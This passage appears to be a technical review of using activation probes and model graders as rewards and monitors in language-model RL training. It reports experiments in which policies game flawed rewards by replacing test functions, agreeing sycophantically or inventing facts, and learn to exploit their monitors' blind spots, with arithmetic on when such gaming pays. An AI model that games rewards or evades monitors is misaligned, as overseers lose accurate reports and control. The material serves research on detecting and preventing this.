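For example, take a policy that has a single adjustable weight and gives the right answer 25 percent of the time. Increasing the weight raises the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of the wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. The right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The average update is then the same for any baseline:

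b = 0: 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.1875

b = 0.25: 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.1875

b = 3: 0.25 × (−2) × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−3) × (−0.25) = 0.1875

Only the noise differs. With a baseline of 0.25, the update from a single rollout is either 0.56 or 0.06, so every rollout pushes the weight in the right direction. With a baseline of 3, it is either −1.5 or 0.75, so training needs many more rollouts before the average becomes clear. A poor probe used as the baseline can therefore slow training, but it doesn't change what the policy is learning to do, and the policy gains nothing by fooling it.

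This argument fails if the baseline depends on the output it applies to. If b is the probe's score for y itself, training rewards R minus that score. With a perfect probe, a right answer gets 1 − 1 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0, so no signal is left. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoid this by using the average probe score of the *other* rollouts for the same problem as each rollout's baseline. They wrote the code for this method but didn't run the comparison, so the argument is the only support in their study for the method's safety.

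*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests a closely related idea. Its method, POISE, samples two rollouts per prompt and uses a probe on each rollout's activations to set the baseline for the other. The probe is a linear regression that predicts the policy's average reward on a prompt from activations at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and from the policy's uncertainty about each token. The training program refits the probe at every step on recent rollouts and their verifier scores.

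The main experiments trained two models on 92,000 prompts in mathematics, code, logic and three other areas, with the same compute budget for each method. These are the averages over 17 benchmarks:

| Training method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO (a refinement of GRPO) | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

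The comparison with RLOO best isolates the probe's effect, because RLOO also used two rollouts per prompt and differed mainly in using the other rollout's actual reward as the baseline. Using the probe's prediction instead added 1.7 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. These gains are modest. An earlier version of *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, with experiments only in mathematics, reported that POISE matched DAPO while using less compute.

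A separate experiment in mathematics shows how much the choice of rollout matters. POISE averaged 50.1 over seven tests, but 40.7 when the baseline for each rollout came from that rollout's own activations. PPO averaged 49.3, so the small probe did at least as well as the second large network that PPO uses for its baseline.

The POISE probe also stayed accurate throughout training, even though it read the live policy. It probably helped that training didn't reward the policy for misleading the probe, and that the probe kept getting new labels. Those labels come from the verifier, however, so a baseline probe can't replace a verifier that is impractical to run on every rollout. It only lets the policy train on more prompts with the same number of verifier scores.

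### Why did PROPEL succeed with a weaker probe?

In PROPEL, Wolf and colleagues' method for training a model to write practice tasks, the probe did replace the expensive check during training, and the share of useful code tasks roughly doubled. Yet the probes had a balanced accuracy of only 0.59 to 0.66, far below what an AUC of 0.98 implies for the puzzle probe. The two projects differed in many other ways:

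| | Arithmetic puzzles | PROPEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the probe predicts | whether an answer is correct | whether a task has the right difficulty |
| Separate check in the reward | none | invalid tasks get −0.2 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 | 0.05 for code, 0.1 for mathematics, none for software engineering |
| Training steps | 100 | 50, or 30 for software engineering |
| Reader model | reloaded from the latest checkpoint | frozen copy of the original model |
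| Policy parameters | 0.5 billion | 4 or 27 billion |

A validity check like PROPEL's might have helped partly with the puzzles. A check that each number appears once would have rejected run B's answer (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice, but it would have accepted the answer that came to 84. Wolf and colleagues' own comparison suggests that PROPEL's check helps but isn't essential.

The KL penalty in the puzzle runs was weak. Its coefficient was 0.001, so the divergence would have had to reach 500 to cancel a gain of 0.5 in the probe's score. PROPEL used coefficients of 0.05 for code and 0.1 for mathematics, and its mathematics run collapsed at 0.02, which is still 20 times the value in the puzzle runs. But PROPEL's software engineering run had no KL penalty and still produced more useful bugs. That run may have stayed close to the original model because it lasted only 30 steps and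 used a tenth of the puzzle runs' learning rate. If a KL penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, then the penalty, a short run and a low learning rate all limit how far the model moves from the original.

Stopping earlier would have prevented the damage in run A, where the verifier's score was 0.57 at the start and 0.58 at step 20. Wolf and colleagues screened their saved checkpoints for signs of collapse, whereas the main reported result for run A comes from its last step. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because by step 20 run A had gained almost nothing and run B was already getting worse. Run A may have had less left to gain because its policy had already trained for 100 steps with the verifier. PROPEL started from a model without such training, and only a tenth of its code tasks were useful.

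The kind of quality that each probe predicted may also matter, because a policy that exploits a probe's preference for certain features can still improve if those features help produce the quality the developers want. Writing "step by step" doesn't make the answer to a sum correct, but the topic of a programming task does affect its difficulty. Although PROPEL's concentration on sorting tasks reduced variety, many of those tasks did have the right difficulty.

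The last difference is the reader model. Yeung and Ramaswamy call theirs frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round, so it changed along with the policy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that treating the probe's score as a plain number during each update doesn't freeze the reader. It removes any direct push towards activations that raise the score, but the reader's weights still change between updates, so the score of a fixed text can drift.

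In two experiments in other settings, rewards that read a frozen model worked better. Fel and colleagues trained a language model to produce less harmful output. Rewards based on a frozen copy of the initial policy led to equally useful but less harmful answers than probes updated during training, though the comparison changed the probe as well as the model it read. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a small network to add a correction to an ordinary reward. The trained model won 90.8 percent of comparisons on a standard test when this network read a frozen model, and 87.1 percent when it read the changing policy. Neither experiment tested a correctness probe, and a drop of a few points is much milder than what happened with the puzzles.

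Drift in the reader might also explain less of the puzzle result than it seems to, because it distorts the policy's training only when it raises the scores of some outputs for a problem more than others.

No experiment has separated these explanations. A first step, which would need no new training, is to run the final outputs of run A through the original reader. If the probe still gives them 0.99, the text alone was enough to produce the high score, and a frozen reader would not have prevented the failure. If the score is much lower, changes in the activations were part of the problem, and the next experiment would be to repeat the run with a frozen reader.

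## How do probes and model graders compare on the same task?

The PROPEL and arithmetic puzzle experiments tested probes, and most of the grader experiments did not include a probe, so differences between their results could come from the tasks. Wong and colleagues tested both a probe and a model grader on the same tasks with the same policy. They trained the policy on an ordinary reward with a known flaw and used a probe or a model grader as a monitor, which checked for gaming and usually lowered the reward when it detected any.

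### Three rewards with known flaws

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. Each setup ran ten times, each with the training data in a different order. Runs lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, with 256 rollouts per step.

| Task | Intended reward | Flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 3 for passing all the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | An answer can replace the function that runs the tests |
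| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own suggestion |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality of writing, weighted equally | Detail counts double |

In the medical task, half of the patients' suggestions are wrong. Exploiting the reward's flaw in the medical or coding task never brings a higher reward than a right answer, and in the biography task, the policy could have raised its reward by writing longer biographies that were also accurate. The policy still learned to game the reward in all three tasks. In coding, all ten runs without a monitor ended in gaming. In biographies, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11, because the policy padded its text with invented facts.

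The probes learned from examples of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination that had nothing to do with the training tasks. They read the live policy. The grader was Qwen3 235B, a model with about 60 times as many parameters as the policy. Its prompt described the task and gave a general definition of gaming, but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the two kinds of monitor were about equally good at telling gaming from honest work:

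| Task | Probe AUC | Grader AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Medical chat | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Biographies | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The test sets differed in size, so gaps this small mean little.

### What happened in training

The first experiments used the coding task and subtracted 3 points, the value of a correct solution, whenever the monitor fired. Most runs still ended in gaming with either monitor. Policies trained with the grader solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than policies trained without the flaw. In each case, the policy had learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

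Accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which monitors would stay effective during training. Qwen3 235B classified 85.7 percent of the test examples correctly, and GLM 5.1, a larger and more capable model, 85.2 percent. But policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor gamed less and solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen. By the end of training, letting the graders reason before answering had made Qwen more accurate but GLM less accurate.

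Adding a second grader to check the first gives less protection than it seems to, because a policy that has learned to get past one grader may also get past others. In Wong and colleagues' first three runs with Qwen as the monitor, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43 percent. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three graders from other developers, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 percent. This fits Gupta and Joshi's report that the errors of nine leading graders overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

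### Random and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors to separate a monitor's error rate from the kind of errors it makes. They flipped a random share of the rollouts' true labels to produce monitors that were 90, 70 and 50 percent accurate. Because the errors were random, the policy had no pattern in them to exploit.

The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing gaming and at letting the policy learn to program. A monitor that misclassified 30 percent of rollouts at random did at least as well as a grader that misclassified about 14 percent, because the grader's errors followed a pattern.

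Some patterns do much more damage than others. Egashira and colleagues tested this by choosing many three-token phrases and, in a separate run for each, making their arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained the phrase. For each phrase they calculated a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if the phrase appears mostly in right answers and negative if it appears mostly in wrong ones.

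Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common before training and had a negative conditional advantage. It leveled off too early when a common phrase had a positive one. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training, before the policy could learn to rely on them. The worst blind spots therefore cover something the policy already does fairly often when its work is bad. Developers can look for such blind spots before training if they have a trusted verifier for a sample of outputs and know which patterns to check.

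### When does gaming pay?

Part of the result in coding follows from simple arithmetic. Wong and colleagues compared what the policy earns on average from gaming with what it earns from an honest attempt. Gaming brings 3.5 points, 3 for passing the replaced tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A monitor with 90 percent accuracy catches it nine times in ten and takes away 3 points each time:

gaming: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

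The policy solved about 35 percent of problems at the time gaming usually broke out, and the monitor wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten:

trying: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work pays better. With a monitor that is 70 percent accurate, the order reverses:

gaming: 3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.4

trying: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65

The lower accuracy hurts twice, because the monitor misses more gaming and also punishes more honest attempts. The same sum works for the real monitors, using their recall and false positive rates on the test examples:

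| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Gaming earns | Trying earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Grader (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By these figures, gaming earned more reward than honest attempts with both real monitors, even before the policy had learned anything about them. The grader was 86 percent accurate, in large part because it rarely flagged honest attempts, but it missed a third of the gaming. The incentive to game can't be the whole explanation, though. Gaming earned almost the same reward as honest attempts with the grader and more than twice as much with the 70 percent simulated monitor, yet the simulated monitor did at least as well in training.

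The sum also gives a general condition. Let s be the share of problems the policy can solve, P the penalty, t the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. Honest work pays better when

t − f > (3 / P) × (1 − s)

The left side is Rad and colleagues' J. With a penalty of 3, J must exceed the share of problems that the policy fails. A value above zero is not enough, because the monitor's penalty has to outweigh a reward that favours gaming. The threshold is 0.51 at a solve rate of 49 percent, 0.65 at 35 percent and 0.80 at 20 percent, so the same monitor may work on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

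Wong and colleagues compared their standard problems, of which the model initially solved about 20 percent, with an easier set, of which it initially solved 49 percent. Without a monitor, every run on the standard set ended in gaming. Only 60 percent of the runs on the easier set did, and gaming took hold about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the gaming.

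In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a similar result in a coding task with the same kind of flaw. A 4-billion-parameter model kept solving easier problems honestly, but a 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer of them, still turned to gaming. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, at limits from 50 down to 10. Both models turned to gaming sooner under lower limits, which supports the idea that a shortage of honest reward drives gaming.

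### Penalise flagged rollouts or drop them?

Instead of subtracting points, developers can drop flagged rollouts from training, an approach called screening. Suppose a group has two rollouts that game the tests, of which the monitor catches one, and two honest failures. The penalty is 3:

| Rollout | Reward before monitoring | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
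| Gaming, caught | 3.5 | −0.58 | none |
| Gaming, missed | 3.5 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Whether training penalizes or drops the rollouts that the monitor catches, it still reinforces the ones that the monitor misses. A penalty also makes the caught rollouts less likely, while dropping them only withholds the reward.

Penalties have a different drawback when all four rollouts in a group fail honestly and the monitor wrongly flags one. The flagged rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, although all four are equally wrong. The policy can learn nothing from this group except how to avoid being flagged. If the flagged rollout is dropped instead, the remaining three have equal rewards and the group has no effect.

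The experiments showed both drawbacks. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. Light penalties failed to stop gaming at all. At half weight the penalty is 1.5, so by the sum above, gaming would still earn 2.0 points and honest work 1.55, even with a perfect monitor. Across all the setups, there was less gaming when the monitor made up a larger share of the reward early in training (correlation −0.65).

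The heaviest penalties caused a new kind of failure, in which the policy ended up producing almost no correct programs. This happened in 40 percent of runs when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight. In theory, doubling the penalty would satisfy the condition for both real monitors. But the condition assumes their recall and false positive rates stay fixed, and a strong penalty gives the policy more incentive to change them.

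Dropping flagged rollouts helped with a probe but had no clear benefit with a grader. It stopped the policy from learning to alter the activations that the probe read, although some runs still ended in gaming that the probe had missed. Even with perfect labels, dropping failed in four of ten runs. The labels defined gaming as replacing the tests without solving the problem, so correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The policy learned from these solutions to replace tests more often. A monitor with a broader definition or a lower threshold would have dropped many of them.

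### The improved monitors

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned in coding to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more gaming and replaced some of the hardest training prompts with easier ones. They also used a more capable grader, and with the probe they dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. The changes in the rate of gaming, compared with training without a monitor, were:

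| Task | Improved probe | Improved grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical chat | −22 points | −23 points |
| Biographies | −9 points | −86 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced gaming to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. Performance fell by about 1 point with the probe and did not measurably fall with the grader. The original probe had not reduced gaming at all, and the new threshold probably explains much of the change. In testing, the probe caught 18 percent of the gaming at the original threshold and 75 percent at the new one. At the new threshold, it also flagged 48 percent of honest answers, so nearly half of them may have dropped out of training. That loss can be acceptable for a task with plenty of rollouts.

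In biographies, the grader stopped the gaming and the probe hardly affected it. The probe had caught 68 percent of hallucinations in its test data, but only about 30 percent of the gaming that emerged in training. If its 32 percent false positive rate from testing held in training, it flagged honest biographies about as often as invented ones, so J was close to zero. The grader's success depended on the lower threshold and the more capable model, since the original grader had failed completely.

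The gaming stopped, but the monitor recovered only about a third of the possible improvement in accuracy. The accuracy score rose from 0.23 before training to 0.32 with the improved grader, while a policy trained without the flaw reached 0.49.

The probe's failure on biographies is surprising, because Prasad and colleagues successfully used probes to reduce false claims in the hallucination project. They trained their probes on millions of labeled claims, which came from the same model they later trained and from the same kind of prompts. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on someone else's hallucination dataset. Their policy was also a third of the size, and may have had less knowledge of historical figures for a probe to detect. The two projects differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but the source of the labels is the easiest for developers to change.

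A test in coding supports this. A probe fitted to outputs from three runs that had already learned to game reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for a probe fitted to unrelated data. When the first probe was used as a monitor, it suppressed gaming in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. However, developers have to let some runs learn to game before they can label the gaming and fit the probe, and they have to notice it themselves. Each run here took 8 to 12 hours on one GPU, so three were practical, but they might not be for a large model.

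Wu and Tang's method did not need labelled examples of gaming. They wrote 60 pairs of everyday sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other not, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a "shortcut" direction. Training then lowered the advantage of rollouts that scored high along this direction. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs that gamed the tests from 99.9 to 24.9 percent and raised its success rate on coding problems from 1.2 to 12.0 percent.

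These comparisons don't show that either signal is better in general. A monitor's AUC before training is a less useful guide than how much gaming it catches in the policy's own outputs as training goes on and how much honest work it flags. Both signals did well where they caught enough of the gaming. Just switching to a stronger model could improve a grader, but improving a probe took better-matched examples, which had to be labeled.

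### When is reading the output enough?

For some kinds of gaming, neither a probe nor a grader is needed. An experiment from July 2026 trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that accepted both the correct answer and the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included this wrong total as a previous attempt's answer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying it every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64 percent to zero.

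A linear probe on the model's activations detected the gaming almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt caught every case, without labels or access to activations. The probe also couldn't give an early warning, since it was barely better than guessing just before the model began to write, with an AUC of 0.565.

A second version required the answer to show several lines of working, in the hope of producing gaming that was harder to detect. Instead of learning to fake the working, the model did the sums honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy sometimes produces, and this model didn't produce convincing fakes. This was a single run with a very small model, and a more capable model might produce them.

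A probe is worth using when the fault can't easily be detected from the output. In the coding task, a search for a new definition of the test function would easily find the tampering. Better still, developers can stop the policy from changing the tests, which Wu and Tang acknowledge is generally simpler than using a model's activations. In a biography, a wrong birth date looks just like a right one, so a probe could save most of the lookups. But the probe also has to detect the fault in the policy's own text, as the failure in biographies shows.

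In an extreme case, the output contains no evidence of the fault. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so only that model was lying. A grader that reads only the denial cannot tell the two apart, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

Probes also did well where the fault was visible but hard to find in a long record of an agent's actions. On a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursued a second goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best grader that read the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps by the agent based on Qwen3.5-397B than a grader based on Kimi K3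 did, at a fraction of the cost per score.

Fitting these probes took about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and adding more was still improving the results. A simpler internal signal, which needs no labels, was sometimes just as good. This signal is the probability that a model assigns to admitting a lie when asked whether it answered truthfully. Across eight models with hidden goals, it had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. However, it did worse than the probes at spotting harmful actions by agents.

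Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes only for detection, so nobody knows how accurate they would remain as part of a reward. In the direct comparison of probes and graders in training, Wong and colleagues used a policy with only 4 billion parameters and flaws they knew about in advance. They could therefore label every case of gaming, and they used labelled examples from the same tasks to set thresholds for the grader and some of the probes. In a real project, developers may not know what the gaming looks like until they find it, and a larger model may find several kinds at once. The detection results suggest that larger models may also represent their own faults more clearly, which would help a probe.

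## When should the expensive verifier be called during training?

During a training run, developers can use a probe or a grader to reward outputs when its score is decisive, and run the external verifier on the rest. This isn't worth the trouble if the verifier is fast. Tan, for example, ran the Dafny verifier on every output, about 200,000 times in one run. If each check costs dollars or takes hours, developers need a rule for deciding which outputs to check.

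### The two-threshold rule

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, derived such a rule for a cheap score between 0 and 1. For each output, the system can accept it, reject it, or run the verifier and follow the result. The aim is to minimise

share of outputs checked + λ1 × share of wrong outputs accepted + λ2 × share of right outputs rejected

The developer chooses λ1 and λ2 to reflect how much harm each mistake does. Let α0 be the share of outputs that are wrong and α1 the share that are right. If the score is calibrated, an output with score w is right with probability w, and the three options have these expected costs:

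check: 1

accept: (λ1 / α0) × (1 − w)

reject: (λ2 / α1) × w

Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when w is above 1 − α0/λ1, and so does rejecting when w is below α1/λ2. The verifier checks everything in between.

Suppose half the outputs are wrong, λ1 is 10 and λ2 is 2. A wrong acceptance then costs as much as 20 checks and a wrong rejection as much as 4. The system should accept above 0.95 and reject below 0.25:

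| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 1 | accept |
| 0.60 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1 | check |
| 0.10 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 1 | reject |

If the penalties for mistakes are small enough, the two bounds cross. Then no output is worth checking, and the system accepts or rejects, whichever has the lower expected penalty. The bounds also move as a policy improves. Once 80 percent of outputs are right, the same λ1 and λ2 give bounds of 0.98 and 0.40.

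### Why a calibrated score can still be useless

Suppose half of all outputs are right and every output gets a score of 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it always falls between the thresholds, so the verifier has to check every output. Now suppose half the outputs score 0.98 and the other half 0.02, also perfectly calibrated. No output needs a check, and the average cost falls from 1 to 0.24, all of which comes from mistakes.

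Kiyani and colleagues define sharpness as how often a score is close to 0 or 1. They measured it on maths problems, using one language model to write answers and another to score them. On easy problems, the scores were on average 0.47 away from 0.5, almost the maximum. On the hardest problems, this distance fell to 0.36, and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.74. The model's scores therefore save the fewest verifier calls on hard problems.

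### Adjusting the thresholds

Because developers rarely have a perfectly calibrated score, Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts from rough thresholds and adjusts them. The developer sets a target, such as accepting at most 5 percent of wrong outputs. Each time the verifier finds a wrong output, the algorithm raises the accept threshold if the output scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if the output scored below it. These adjustments balance when 5 percent of wrong outputs score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the reject threshold in the same way, using the right outputs.

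This works only if the verifier also checks some of the outputs that the system would accept or reject on the initial score alone. Without those checks, wrong acceptances would go undetected. The algorithm picks a small share of these outputs at random and gives each result extra weight to account for the ones it skipped. At a checking rate of 10 percent, each result counts ten times.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that the error rates stay near their targets for any sequence of outputs, though the guarantee is loose when there are few checks. With 10,000 wrong outputs, a 5 percent checking rate and a step size of 0.05, the bound at 95 percent confidence allows an error rate 14 percentage points above the target. The measured rates were much closer to their targets. On maths problems with a 5 percent target, they ended between 4.3 and 5.3 percent.

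The largest saving came on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model filled in one cell at a time and a program could check each move:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Verifier calls per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Error targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error targets of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

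On the hardest maths problems, where the score was less sharp, 2 calls per problem gave 60 percent accuracy and 2.8 calls gave 63.5 percent.

### What changes when the model is training

In these experiments, the model that produced the outputs stayed fixed, as the threshold formula assumes. Training changes the outputs and favours those overrated by the score used to decide when to call the verifier. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle run, probe score and accuracy diverged after about 30 steps, and the probe's average score ended at 0.99. An accept threshold of 0.95 would have let at least four in five of the outputs at the end of the run skip the verifier. Fixed thresholds can therefore lead to the fewest checks when the score is least reliable.

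Adjustable thresholds would work better. As random checks turned up wrong outputs with high scores, the accept threshold would rise until nearly everything went to the verifier. That is the right response, but it would save few verifier calls. The guarantee also covers only the average over a run. If no wrong outputs were accepted in the first nine tenths of a run and half of them were accepted in the last tenth, the average would still be 5 percent, and the developer would be left with the model from the end of the run.

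Mistakes also do more harm in training than in use, because each wrongly accepted answer makes similar answers more likely. This is a reason to set λ1 high and to run most random checks on high-scoring outputs.

In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a similar rule for use during training. The rule uses a score that takes little compute to decide whether to include an output in the update, send it to a second verifier, or exclude it. Before adopting a rule, they test it on labelled outputs and require a statistical bound on the share of admitted outputs that push the policy the wrong way. They need a new test whenever the policy's outputs change. On primary-school maths with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 41 percent of outputs entered the updates, and 7.0 percent of those pushed the policy the wrong way, against a limit of 8 percent. When the same number of outputs was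 selected at random, that share was 2.6 percentage points higher.

Renewing the test can require many labels. Suppose a developer compares 20 candidate rules at 95 percent confidence, and the best one admits 40 percent of outputs, 4 percent of which push training in the wrong direction. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, the developer would need about 14,000 labels to show that this rule meets the 8 percent limit, or more than 220,000 if the true share were 7 percent.

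### Checking only the uncertain outputs

In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose improvements to machine-learning programs. Testing a proposal means running the changed program, which often involves training a model. They fine-tuned a grader to predict whether a proposal would help, and ran it 16 times on each proposal. If at most three of the 16 predictions disagreed with the majority, the majority set the reward. Otherwise they ran the changed program.

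About 36.3 percent of proposals needed a run, so a budget of 10,000 runs lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. A 9-billion-parameter policy scored an average of 25.2 on a set of machine-learning tasks, compared with 19.6 when every proposal was run. For a 35-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 24.6 and 19.3. The comparison leaves out the compute for the grader's 16 answers, but that may be a small part of the total on tasks where each run trains a model.

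On held-out examples, this rule sent about 30 percent of proposals to a real run and caught about 70 percent of the grader's errors. It missed the rest because the grader's verdicts agreed. The larger grader was wrong on 37 percent of examples. If its majority verdicts were wrong about as often, roughly one in six of the verdicts that Bai and colleagues used without a run would have been wrong. They don't describe any random checks of these verdicts, so they could have missed a policy learning to write proposals that the grader consistently overrated. The higher scores after training suggest that this didn't do much damage within 110 steps.

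### VeriCUA: learning when to investigate

A grader can also be trained to judge when a closer look is worthwhile. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such a grader receives the agent's actions and its last few screenshots, which may not show whether a file was saved or a setting changed.

The grader first lists the conditions for success and marks each as met, broken or unresolved. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the unresolved conditions to a separate inspection agent, which opens menus and files on the same computer and reports back. (The paper calls this agent the Probe, but it is not an activation probe.) Choosing the right conditions to check saves a lot of work. If the task was to add notes to every slide, finding one slide without notes is enough to show that it failed. When GPT-5.4 was the grader, it requested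 a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

The grader was itself trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on exact checks of the tasks:

| Verdict | Without inspection | With inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With these numbers, a grader that would be right with probability c from the screenshots alone earns 1.7c − 0.7 on average without inspecting. An inspection that always revealed the truth would earn 0.7, so inspecting earns more when c is below 0.82. This is the two-threshold rule with bounds at 0.18 and 0.82. The range between the bounds is usually narrower when inspections are less reliable.

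The trained 4-billion-parameter grader matched the exact checks on 74.1 percent of cases, averaged over three sets of tasks. GPT-5.4 with example prompts matched them on 68.7 percent and used about twice as many inspection tokens. On desktop tasks, the trained grader matched the checks on 74.1 percent of cases with no inspection allowed and 82.0 percent with up to two rounds of inspection.

Wang and colleagues then used the grader as the reward for a computer-use agent, and the gains were small. The agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 123, compared with 128 when an untrained version of the grader supplied the reward. On tasks involving several applications, which were not in the training set, it solved 17 of 74, up from 13.

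During the agent's training, the grader requested an inspection for only 4.3 percent of rollouts and agreed with the exact checks on 81.4 percent. Wrongly rejected successes and missing verdicts can explain at most 5 points of the remaining 18.6 percent, so the grader accepted a failure in at least 13 percent of rollouts. A policy can learn to exploit these false acceptances, and inspecting only doubtful cases doesn't catch them.

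### Random checks that correct the reward

Random checks can do more than reveal errors. If the developer combines them with the cheap score correctly, they remove its bias from the average reward. Let g be the cheap score, Y the verifier's result and p the probability of a check. The reward is

not checked: g

checked: g + (Y − g) / p

Suppose a probe or model grader gives a wrong answer a score of 0.8, the verifier would give it 0, and the verifier checks 5 percent of outputs. The answer's reward is 0.8 when it isn't checked and 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2 when it is, so its average reward is exactly 0, the same as the verifier's score. If the developer just replaced the probe or grader's score with the verifier's on checked outputs, the average would be 0.76, and training would still reward the wrong answer.

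*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tested both methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model doing arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned a classmate's answer, which was right 30 percent of the time. Half of the proxy score came from a probe (AUC 0.89) on a frozen model, and the other half rewarded agreeing with the classmate, which was a deliberate flaw.

| Reward | Verifier calls | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
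| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap score only | 0 | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| Verifier's result replaces the cheap score on 5% | 1,242 | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| Cheap score with correction, 5% checked | 1,263 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Verifier's result on 5%, zero for the rest | 1,288 | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Verifier on everything | 25,600 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With the correction, replacing the proxy score on 5 percent of outputs was enough. Without it, the policy learned to copy the classmate almost every time, and increasing the share to 20 percent raised final accuracy only to 44.8 percent.

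Training on only the 5 percent of outputs that were verified, and ignoring the probe's score, eventually did just as well, but more slowly. A good probe score makes the corrections smaller, which reduces the noise in the reward. But Wang's best version of the correction used 5,384 verifier calls, including 4,096 to label the data for fitting the probe, and averaged 94.9 percent accuracy. Ignoring the probe's score and checking 20 percent of outputs took 5,060 calls and averaged 93.6 percent.

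The checking rate can vary with the score, as long as every output has some chance of being checked and p in the formula is the rate for that output. For example, a developer could check every output that scores between the two thresholds and 5 percent of the rest. The correction doesn't work with rules that never check the confident cases, such as Bai and colleagues' rule.

The correction also works less well with GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a 5 percent checking rate, two thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no check, and the division scales the advantages from their unchecked scores up to full size. In a group with a correction of −15.2, the division shrinks the correction to about −2.6. Wang used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

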